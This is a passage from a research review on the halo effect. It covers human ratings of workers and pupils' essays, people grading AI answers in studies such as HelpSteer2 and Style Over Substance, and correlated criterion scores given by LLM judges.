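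This is stronger evidence of distorted judgement than the ratings of the Belgian's accent, because the words of the essay were identical and the students had everything they needed to assess them. Nisbett and Wilson did not count it as a halo effect in the strict sense, because Landy and Sigall had changed a single attribute of the author and measured opinions of her work. Nobody seems to have asked the students whether the photograph influenced them, but Nisbett and Wilson thought the students would have been horrified to learn that it had.

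### The dispute over job appraisal

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies to estimate how much of the agreement between workers' scores on different dimensions is real. A general factor here is the extent to which people who do well on one part of a job also do well on the others. If two supervisors each rate a different quality, one rater's halo can't link the scores, as with the essay markers who each scored a single trait. Both ratings will still contain errors that have to be allowed for.

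They estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33 per cent in supervisors' ratings and by 63 per cent in colleagues' ratings. After they removed halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the variance. So the halo was large, but workers who were good at one part of the job did tend to be good at most others.

If two qualities really correlate at 0.60, these percentages imply that supervisors' ratings of them would correlate at about 0.80 and colleagues' ratings at about 0.98, so colleagues would barely distinguish the two. Halo would then account for 25 per cent of the inflated correlation for supervisors and 39 per cent for colleagues. For Lai, Wolfe and Vickers's essay markers, the share was 16 to 24 per cent, a little lower than for supervisors, but those figures include no correction for random error.

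The textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 2* also says that halo is more common in colleagues' ratings and more likely when raters don't know the job or the person well. This fits the idea that raters rely on a general impression when they lack knowledge. The 60 per cent figure may be too high, because two supervisors who have heard the same stories about an employee can share a halo.

In their 1993 review, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt disputed that halo is common or harmful, and pointed out that any harm depends on what the ratings are for. Kim explains that if an employer or examiner only wants to rank people by overall performance, scores that move together may do no damage and can even make the ranking more reliable. But the same scores are of little use for telling people their strengths and weaknesses.

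In a 1989 meta-analysis, Murphy and Balzer had already tested whether raters who showed more halo were less accurate. They compared six measures of three rating errors, including halo, with four measures of accuracy. Kim reports that the relationship between halo and accuracy was weak. Cooper had called this the "halo-accuracy paradox" in 1981. It may arise partly because some measures of halo also counted real correlation between the qualities being rated.

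But a real halo can also improve accuracy. Suppose a supervisor has separate impressions of two skills, and each impression contains as much random error as real variation between workers. The first impression alone then correlates at 0.71 with the workers' true level of the first skill. Now suppose the supervisor lets the second impression influence the first, so that the score for the first skill is the average of the two impressions.

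| Real correlation between the skills | Accuracy without the halo | Accuracy with the halo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

When the skills nearly always go together, a rater's impression of one is also useful evidence about the other, so blending the two impressions cancels some of the random error, but when the skills often diverge, blending mostly adds irrelevant information. Even in the top row, a worker who is excellent at one skill and hopeless at the other still gets a misleading score.

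The example also helps to explain why training people to avoid halo may not make their ratings more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training in avoiding rating errors, training in rating accurately, both or neither, and had them rate workers on videotape. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made them more accurate, but people who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. Raters who are told to avoid halo can comply by spreading out their scores, even if they don't know which ones should be lower.

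The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Viswesvaran and colleagues found both a large halo and a large real correlation, and Murphy and his colleagues' argument is strongest when the real correlation is large. A lower correlation between a grader's scores does not by itself mean the grading is better.

### Spelling, vocabulary and other scores for an essay

Essay markers usually know nothing about the writer and have only the text, which they can reread. Even so, one feature of the text can influence the marks they give for other features.

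Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, summarise experiments in which researchers altered one feature of an essay. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) used two graduate-level texts. One had good grammar and spelling but did not address the required content, and markers still rated its content well. The other covered the content adequately in poor English, and markers rated its content low. Using a rubric did not prevent this. The two texts are discordant answers, like the pleasant and clumsy replies about paracetamol. With only two texts, the result may partly depend on the ones chosen.

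Researchers have found similar effects in essays by upper-secondary pupils learning English:

- Vögelin and colleagues (2019) varied the vocabulary, and better words raised the scores for grammar, for the introduction and conclusion, and for the essay overall.
- In a 2020 experiment, Vögelin and colleagues varied the organisation, which shifted the scores on every other criterion. The effects were stronger in weak essays, as they had been with Landy and Sigall's photographs.
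- Jansen and colleagues (2021) varied the spelling. It affected five other criteria, among them the support for arguments, but not the score for the introduction and conclusion.

These experiments used only a few altered texts. Trüb and colleagues instead used 34 unaltered stories by sixth-graders in their fourth year of English. Each of 200 trainee primary teachers marked four randomly chosen stories on nine criteria, from spelling to whether the story caught the reader's attention. Two experienced markers provided reference scores. For each criterion, the researchers used regression to predict the trainees' scores from the reference scores on all nine criteria.

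Each coefficient below is the change in a trainee's score, in standard deviations, when the expert score named at the top rises by one standard deviation and the other eight stay the same. As with the invented judge, any weight on a criterion other than the one being scored is a possible sign of halo.

| Criterion the trainees scored | Same criterion | Vocabulary | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
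| Vocabulary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Spelling | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Coherence of the story | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Complexity of grammar | 0.16 (n.s.) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Effect on the reader | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.14 |

Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. Vocabulary and spelling each had a significant effect on seven of the other eight criteria. Punctuation affected four, but only by 0.10 to 0.12. Good spelling raised a pupil's score for grammatical correctness more than good grammar did.

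A simpler check, correlating the trainees' scores for grammatical correctness with the experts', would have missed this. It gives a respectable-looking correlation of 0.50, but most of that agreement seems to have arisen because pupils with good grammar also tended to have good spelling and vocabulary.

Trüb and colleagues conclude that other qualities outweighed the one being marked on three criteria: grammatical complexity, grammatical correctness and the story's effect on the reader. This overstates the result for complexity. Its coefficient of 0.16 was not significant, but it was larger than the 0.13 for coherence, which was significant because its margin of error was smaller. The margins for all the coefficients may also be too narrow, because the analysis allowed for differences between trainees but not for the fact that about 23 people marked each story. If a story had an oddity that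 the nine expert scores missed, it would have affected all 23 people's marks.

Some of what the last column shows may not be a halo either. An inexperienced marker who sees a child's misspelling "wosent" may reasonably wonder whether the verb is wrong too. Trüb and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and grammar may be hard to assess separately in English. Three-quarters of the trainees had never assessed an English text, and all of them gave each story an overall mark before they saw the nine criteria. Kim notes that a general impression can shape the separate scores when raters give an overall rating first, so this procedure may have made the halo larger than in ordinary marking.

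The trainees agreed best with the experts on vocabulary, at 0.60, and spelling, at 0.56, and worst on coherence, at 0.34. So the features that influenced other scores were also the ones that trainees could judge best. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers reached a compatible result in their 2015 study of how to tell real from illusory halo in school essays. Trüb and colleagues report that the study found halo affected scores for organisation most and scores for conventions such as spelling and punctuation least. A marker can point to a misspelt word, but has to form an opinion about whether an essay is coherent, and that opinion is easier to influence.

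This resembles the salient dimension account more than the general impression account, which best fit ratings of people. But in a 2025 study of argumentative essays from a large collection, Lohmann and colleagues found that language quality affected the scores for structure and content, and that content also affected the scores for language and structure.

### The order of the criteria

If a marker's first score influences the next, the order of the criteria should affect the scores. Eye-tracking research gives some reason to expect this. Kim describes a 2015 study by Winke and Lim in which markers spent the most time looking at the leftmost criterion on the scoring grid and the least on the rightmost.

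Kim directly tested the effect of the order of criteria, using 30 essays about smoking in restaurants. Eleven newly trained markers scored every essay on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They did this three times, at least a week apart, once with the criteria in the usual order, once in reverse and once in random order. The screen showed one criterion at a time, and markers could not go back to change a score.

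| | Usual order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Average variance of one essay's scores | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Distinct levels of criterion difficulty | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |
| Markers who appeared to show a halo | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Kim concluded that random order reduced the halo, based mainly on the third row, an index of how clearly the markers as a group treated some criteria as harder than others. Like Jin and Chiu's model, this index can miss a halo that leaves average scores unchanged, and it can also change when the halo has not. The other rows provide little evidence that random order helped. The correlation was only 0.02 lower than with the usual order, the scores for each essay were slightly less spread out, and two markers appeared to show a halo whatever the order.

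Kim's explanation is still plausible. Both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, so markers moved straight from one criterion to a similar one. In random order, the correlations within these two pairs fell by 0.03 or 0.04. A drop that small would be easy to miss with eleven markers, and it would not correct badly distorted scores.

The difference was much bigger between these markers and the four experienced teachers whom Kim used to check the essays. The teachers scored one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions and the essays reshuffled each time. Their scores on different criteria correlated at 0.39 on average, about half the figure for the new markers. Both groups marked the same essays, so differences in the essays can't explain the gap. The separate sessions may have reduced the halo, but so may the teachers' experience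 of at least three years, and Kim did not design the comparison to separate the two effects.

### From workers and essays to AI answers

A grader who sees one answer from an unnamed chatbot mostly can't benefit from a halo in the way that a supervisor who knows the worker well might, because the grader's impression comes only from the answer being scored. If the grader knows which company made the chatbot, the company's reputation could sway the scores as the writer's photograph did in Landy and Sigall's study, although a reputation may at least reflect past performance.

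Essay marking is closer to grading AI answers, but the trainee teachers could see most of what they had to judge on the page. They could have checked the punctuation or grammar by rereading the story, whereas a grader who doesn't know the paracetamol limit can't tell that 8 grams is too much by rereading the reply. That grader has to look up the limit or guess, and a confident, well-organised reply makes a favourable guess more likely. This requires only the weaker kind of halo, in which an impression substitutes for missing information, so the effect on correctness scores for AI answers could be larger than the effect on scores for the visible qualities of an essay.

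The features that cause halo effects will also be different in AI answers. The sixth-graders' spelling varied enormously, but current chatbots rarely misspell anything, so spelling can hardly explain why one answer scores higher than another. Length, formatting and tone vary much more, but it would take evidence from AI answers to show whether they influence graders the way spelling influenced the trainees.

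Finally, the real correlations between qualities may be lower in AI answers than in pupils' essays. Good language in a pupil's essay is some evidence of good content, because a pupil with a wide vocabulary has often learned other things as well, but a language model can write equally smooth prose about a correct dose and a dangerous one. Where fluency and correctness are only loosely related, a grader who blends them is closer to the bottom row of the table on the two skills, where the halo made the scores less accurate.

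## Studies of people grading AI answers

In experiments, people report fewer factual errors in an AI answer when it sounds confident, and they rate a short answer as less accurate than a longer one even if both are correct. The evidence that warmth makes answers seem more accurate is weaker. Large collections of human ratings are less informative than these experiments, because the very high correlations between scores on different dimensions have several possible causes.

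### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 is a widely used set of ratings for training reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 people in the United States scored 21,362 responses, most of them written by language models, from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. At least three people scored each response. An earlier dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, introduced, had 37,120 responses and only one annotator for each. The correlations with helpfulness were as follows:

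| Dimension | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same correlation of 0.94 in a sample of HelpSteer2 and concluded that the correctness labels partly reflect something other than correctness. That may be true, but the correlation can't establish it.

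One reason is that the definitions overlap. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and they count completeness as part of correctness. A response can get a 4 for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail and finishes the user's task. A response that does half the task should therefore lose points on both dimensions, even from a perfect annotator.

The quality of the responses also affects how the scores correlate. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so incoherence rarely made a response unhelpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness and correctness became a stronger one. Averaging several annotators' scores would further raise the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, because it cancels some of the random error.

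Two people who scored the same response agreed at 0.79 on helpfulness and 0.79 on correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, the average scores of two separate groups of three people should correlate at about 0.92 on a single dimension. If each person's errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the correlation between the two dimensions could not exceed 0.92 either, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94, so each person's errors on the two dimensions must be correlated.

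Either a halo or leniency would produce this pattern. An annotator who overlooks an invented fact will also overrate the response on both dimensions, but both scores are reasonable given what the annotator believes.

Coherence and correctness scores in the first HelpSteer are more suggestive of a halo effect. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7 per cent of the variance in helpfulness (0.8525 squared), and Wang and colleagues report that all four dimensions together account for 73.0 per cent. Coherence therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction, despite its own correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. This is possible only if coherence and correctness scores correlate with each other at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Their definitions have much less in common, since coherence concerns clear and consistent expression and correctness concerns facts. A halo effect could explain the correlation, because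 the same person gave both scores. But a model that misunderstands a question may well write something both muddled and wrong, which would also lower both scores.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines included examples from which annotators could see that the same reply might deserve different scores on different dimensions. In one, a reply that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence.

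Machine translation researchers had met a similar problem years before. They often scored translations separately for fluency (how well the translation reads) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps). In 2007 the organisers of a leading annual evaluation found the two scores so closely correlated that they doubted whether people could separate them. Their data could not show how much of the correlation came from the translations rather than the graders either, because a garbled translation usually loses some of the meaning too. The next year they dropped both scales and relied on simpler judgements, such as ranking translations from best to worst.

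### Answers to the wrong question

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, made some responses worse on one dimension, relevance, without editing them. They paired some requests with responses that the same model had written for different requests. On average, these responses should be as factually sound as other responses and should contradict themselves no more often.

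A study of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides used the mismatched responses as quality checks. Crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in each text. Their instructions were to judge each kind separately where possible. The instructions also covered mismatched responses, since correct but irrelevant information was still supposed to pass on factuality and self-contradiction.

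The crowdworkers rightly marked the mismatched responses down for relevance, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the other responses. They did not find more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in the mismatched responses.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers quickly decided a response was bad and then assumed that it contained errors. This is the general impression account, but if it were the whole explanation, every score should fall. Perhaps an impression influences a score more when the right score is hard to judge. The crowdworkers agreed with one another least on factuality (0.64) and most on refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot. When the trainee teachers marked children's stories, spelling and vocabulary similarly swayed their scores for qualities that were harder to judge.

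Inadequate discrimination could also explain the result. In everyday language, a summary of the wrong article is an incorrect summary, and some crowdworkers may have ticked "factually incorrect" in that sense. Others may have looked for the summary's claims in the article on the screen and not found them. Whatever the mechanism, irrelevance lowered the factuality scores even though the crowdworkers were directly instructed to judge the two separately.

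### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set of answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers again checked the answers for errors, this time 1,500 of them. The three researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

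The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error. It leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Sound confident | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowdworkers missed most errors in every version except the cautious one. Of the three levels of confidence, they found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most, and the most in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. For every ten confident answers in which the researchers found an error, the crowdworkers reported about one, compared with nearly six for the cautious answers.

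Comparing the crowdworkers' figures with the researchers' is essential because the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong, which the crowdworkers' figures alone would not have shown.

The researchers' error rates are imprecise, however, because they are based on only about 50 to 60 answers for each version. The true error rates of the confident and cautious answers may be the same. There is stronger evidence that tone affected the crowdworkers, who underestimated the error rate by 22 percentage points for confident answers and 5 points for cautious ones. That 17-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so a confident tone probably did make them miss more errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could have recognised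 the confident answers.

Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people could verify two news summaries in that time. Someone who hasn't checked a claim has to guess, and a confident tone makes them more likely to guess that it is correct. This is the weaker kind of halo, in which an impression fills in for missing information, although here the information could be found with a search.

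Confidence may also have made crowdworkers less likely to report repetition, which anyone can check by rereading. They found it in 1.2 per cent of the confident answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5 per cent. For answers written without a special instruction, the figures were 3.2 and 5.1 per cent. The researchers' 10.5 per cent amounts to about six answers, so this is weak evidence. Confidence had no significant effect on the crowdworkers' scores for relevance, formatting or self-contradiction.

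Complex language did not have the same influence. Hosking and colleagues had expected long words and technical terms to make an answer seem more knowledgeable and therefore more accurate, but the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that any impressive feature of an answer will raise its correctness score. The result fits the salient dimension account a little better, if confidence stands out to readers and vocabulary does not.

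Confident answers also got higher scores for overall quality from a different group of people, with a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and overall quality. A developer who trains a model on such scores will reward confidence, regardless of which rating influenced the other. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, did sound more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

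### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the content more tightly. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but written in the English of a language learner. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that did not fit the description.

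In the first round, 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. In a second round, people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which start at 1,000. A 100-point lead gives an answer about a 64 per cent chance of winning a comparison.

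| Answer | Crowd: overall | Crowd: accuracy | Experts: overall | Experts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 |
| Three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1044 |
| Bad grammar but no factual errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1015 | 1108 | 1076 |

Wu and Aji's main finding, that people rated false answers above short or ungrammatical ones, fairly describes the crowdworkers but not the experts. The crowdworkers gave even full-length answers with major factual errors an overall rating of 1025, above the short correct answers and level with the ungrammatical ones. The experts gave the same answers 892, well below both. They rated full-length answers with errors above short correct and ungrammatical ones only when the answers contained a single minor error, such as an invented name, and many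 readers would agree with them.

The accuracy ratings are better evidence of a halo than the overall ratings, which can't establish one because crowdworkers may simply have wanted more detail. Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, so neither length nor grammar should affect it. Yet halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy score from crowdworkers by 93 points, while adding three minor errors lowered it by only 20. Correct answers in bad grammar also scored no higher for accuracy than fluent answers with three errors.

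The crowdworkers even gave nearly the same accuracy rating to short answers with major errors (955) and short correct answers (963). The errors were obvious. One answer about stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Doubting that advice takes no medical training, so many crowdworkers probably weren't reading closely.

Careless reading and a halo would affect these ratings differently. Crowdworkers who chose at random would pull every rating towards 1,000, which would hide the difference between true and false answers. But random choices could not push short correct answers below full-length ones with errors, so length itself must have influenced the accuracy judgements. Some crowdworkers may have taken "accurate" to mean "thorough", which would be inadequate discrimination, while others may have trusted an answer more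 because it was longer.

The experts' accuracy ratings look similar to the crowd's in one respect, since short correct answers (1040) did no better than full-length ones with three minor errors (1044). But the experts' ratings are much less precise. Each kind of answer comes up only about 33 times in a sample of 200 comparisons, so a difference of 100 points could easily be chance. The experts did clearly notice serious errors. Graders who are able and willing to check an answer seem to be misled less, though its length may still influence them.

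### Warmth and empathy

People might give a sympathetic reply about toothache a higher correctness score because it is kind. The closest test of this is *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), in which 115 people, mostly students, talked to a chatbot about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. Hidden instructions set how warm and how competent the chatbot should be, at three levels each. For about half of the participants, the instructions instead varied affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels or thinks).

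Participants rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale after every second exchange. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the lowest and highest levels of each instruction.

| Instruction that changed | Rated warmth | Rated competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Competence | +0.9 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Affective empathy | +1.3 | −0.2 (n.s.) | n.s. |
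| Cognitive empathy | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Warmth raised the chatbot's rated competence, but only a seventh as much as it raised its rated warmth. A more competent chatbot was rated 0.9 points warmer, a larger effect than warmth had on rated competence. If this is a halo effect, competence is the stronger source of it.

This may not be a halo effect, though, because the chatbot wrote its replies live, and an instruction to show minimal warmth could easily have made it curt and less informative. The participants would then have been right to call it less competent. Similarly, a chatbot told to be incompetent may give unpleasant answers. Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the facts in the replies were equally good at every level.

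The results for affective empathy give another reason to doubt that an impression of warmth spread to competence. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem warmer by 1.3 points. At the same rate of spread as before, rated competence should have risen by about 0.2, but it fell by about 0.2, a change that was not significant. The warmth instruction may therefore have raised competence ratings through some other change in the replies, such as fuller explanations. The comparison is less secure because different people took part in the two halves of the experiment.

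*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 303 replies by language models with 290 by people with a background in psychology, all to posts from Reddit users looking for support. Raters scored the models' replies higher on empathy (averages of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for the human replies) and on appropriateness. A halo effect could link the two scores, but an empathetic reply to someone in distress is usually more appropriate anyway.

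The models' replies also contained more of what people count as empathy. Nearly all restated the person's situation and said that the person's feelings were understandable. A single template of such moves, in a fairly fixed order, fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the replies. If a model produces the same sympathetic opening almost every time, the opening is little help in judging the advice that follows, so a halo from warmth would be more misleading.

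*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) offers evidence against a halo that raises every score equally. The study used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In two experiments, with final samples of 641 and 500, each participant read five texts and scored them from 1 to 5 on overall quality and three kinds of empathy.

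| | Human text, first experiment | AI text, first experiment | Human text, second experiment | AI text, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.58 | 4.02 | 3.46 | 4.05 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.56 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.92 | 4.23 | 3.93 | 4.28 |

Motivational empathy here means that the author seems to want to help. The AI texts scored higher on all three rows, both times. They did not score higher on emotional empathy, which participants judged by whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions or to have been in a similar situation. In the first experiment, the AI texts scored 0.08 to 0.17 points lower on emotional empathy, depending on what participants believed about the author, though this could be chance.

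The better overall impression of the AI texts did not raise every score by a similar amount, because emotional empathy did not go up. The participants could therefore keep at least one dimension apart from their general opinion, even though they scored all four dimensions of a text together, which should have made a halo effect more likely. It may have helped that the question about emotional empathy was fairly specific, since "Has this author been through something similar?" leaves less room for a general impression than "Is this good advice?"

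A smaller halo could still have affected the scores, because equal scores don't mean that the texts were equal. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 17 per cent of the human replies and none of the models' replies mentioned a personal experience. If GPT-4's advice also lacked such experiences, accurate raters should have scored it clearly lower on emotional empathy, and a halo from its other merits could have raised its score to match the humans'. But Festor and colleagues picked texts whose human or AI writers had been told to sound human, and chose the 50 most convincing from each source, so GPT-4 may well have invented some personal experiences.

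The same study also labeled the advice as written by a person or by an AI, whether or not this was true, so the same texts appeared under both labels. In the second experiment, which made the label hard to miss, the "AI" label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. The effects on cognitive and motivational empathy were not significant by the study's strict standard. In the first experiment, where almost a third of participants could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards, the label had no significant effect on any of the ratings.

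As with the photograph in Landy and Sigall's essay experiment, a belief about the author changed the scores for identical words. The drop in emotional empathy is easier to justify than the drop in overall quality, because a reader who thinks a machine wrote the advice has good reason to doubt that the author has been through a break-up. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reis and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed an AI had helped write it.

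These studies of warmth and empathy did not include ratings of factual correctness. Trust and competence are related to correctness, but someone can trust a chatbot in general and still doubt a particular dose. A direct test would add or remove the sympathetic sentences in the paracetamol reply and compare the correctness scores. It would also need a version of the reply with the correct dose, 4 grams, to see whether sympathy makes graders miss errors or just raises all correctness scores.

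### What public votes can show

The public leaderboard Arena has far more human judgements than any of these experiments. The term in its formula that adjusts for style measures only how strongly length and formatting are associated with winning, though it is sometimes read as a measure of how much style fools people.

Suppose the style term is 0.3 for an answer with more headings and detail, and the two models are otherwise equally strong. The formula then gives this answer a 57 per cent chance of winning. Voters might prefer it because it is easier to read, because the extra length contains something useful, or because it looks more authoritative and so seems more likely to be true. Only the last of these is a halo effect on correctness. All three would produce the same 57 per cent, so more votes would make the figure more precise but would not show why voters preferred the answer.

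Preferences for answers that contain errors are ambiguous for the same reason. Hosking and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But these percentages do not show how many of the preferred answers were wrong, or whether the people who chose them noticed the errors.

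People may also give correctness little weight in an overall judgement, even when they notice errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group rate overall quality and another look for specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group also gave overall scores after looking for errors, and these scores matched almost every kind of error more closely than the first group's did. Arena does not give its voters a list of errors to check.

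To find a halo on correctness, a leaderboard would have to ask voters about correctness separately and check their judgements against the facts. Wu and Aji's two rounds suggest what this might show. Among correct answers, crowdworkers tended to prefer the longer version and also to judge it more accurate. It led the shorter one by 121 points in their overall choices and by 93 points in their accuracy judgements. Arena's voters may be different, because they ask their own questions and have more reason to care whether the answer is right.

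## Patterns in the scores that language models give

LLM judges tend to give an answer similar scores on dimensions that should be separate, and they agree less with people about answers whose quality differs across dimensions. A halo effect would produce both patterns, but so could real correlation between the dimensions or a halo effect in the human scores used for comparison. The most careful comparison with trained human raters did not settle whether people or models show the larger halo effect.

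### Style and the overall verdict

Some of the early evidence came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Arena that uses an LLM judge in place of human voters. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt so that the judge compared the two answers on five criteria before giving its overall verdict in the same reply. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges.

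| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges give style and completeness more weight than correctness and safety. They may be right, but these correlations are weak evidence because they compare whole models. Each model has one style score and one overall score, both averaged over hundreds of questions, which removes most of what is specific to a single answer.

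An invented example shows how much averaging over questions can raise the correlation between two scores. Suppose that models differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a judge's style and overall scores both reflect this ability. Each score also varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other score. The two scores would correlate at only 0.20 on single answers, but at 0.99 once each model's scores were averaged over 500 questions.

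The choice of models also matters. The study included versions of GPT-4 as well as OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that weak will lose to GPT-4 on both style and correctness, even if the judge is perfect.

Individual judgments are more informative. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, looking for a few underlying factors that could account for the scores on all five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style depended almost equally on the first factor. Correctness also depended on a second, so it was partly separate from the other two. The published figures imply that correctness and style scores correlated at about 0.81 on single answers. That is well below 0.999 but still high, given that a language model can easily write answers with any combination of the two qualities.

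Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. The prompt defined correctness to include being free of typos and following the user's instructions on style and formatting, so an answer that ignores a request for a formal tone should lose on both correctness and style. The prompt also listed style last, directly before the overall verdict. Because a language model writes its reply in order, its choice on style might have influenced the verdict. But position can't be the whole explanation, because conciseness came just before style and hardly correlated with the verdict.

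Safety was separate from the other criteria in the factor analysis, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o judged it independently. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, and judges were instructed to declare a tie when in doubt. With so many ties, the safety scores varied too little to show a strong correlation with the other criteria.

### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark and five criteria with four judges, two from OpenAI and two open-weight models. In the main results, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the judges, although the prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria and gave the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness.

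The figure of 0.93 has the same weakness as the figure for style if it compares the ranks of whole models, as the high values suggest. The models again ranged from OPT-125M to GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues call the result "factor collapse" and argue that the criteria are practically interchangeable. This is a fair warning to anyone who uses the benchmark to rank models separately on each criterion, but it is less clear that the judges couldn't distinguish the criteria in a single answer.

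The study also measured how well a judge's five criterion scores predicted its own overall verdict. One regression estimated the best weights for the criteria, and a second also allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts that the better of the two did not explain.

| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
|---|---|
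| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The large unexplained shares in these figures are not a sign of a halo. A judge with a total halo would form one opinion of the answer and repeat it in all five criterion scores and the verdict, so its unexplained share would be zero. The share would also be zero for a judge that scored the criteria independently and then added them up. The measure shows whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores, but it gives little information about how the judge arrived at those scores.

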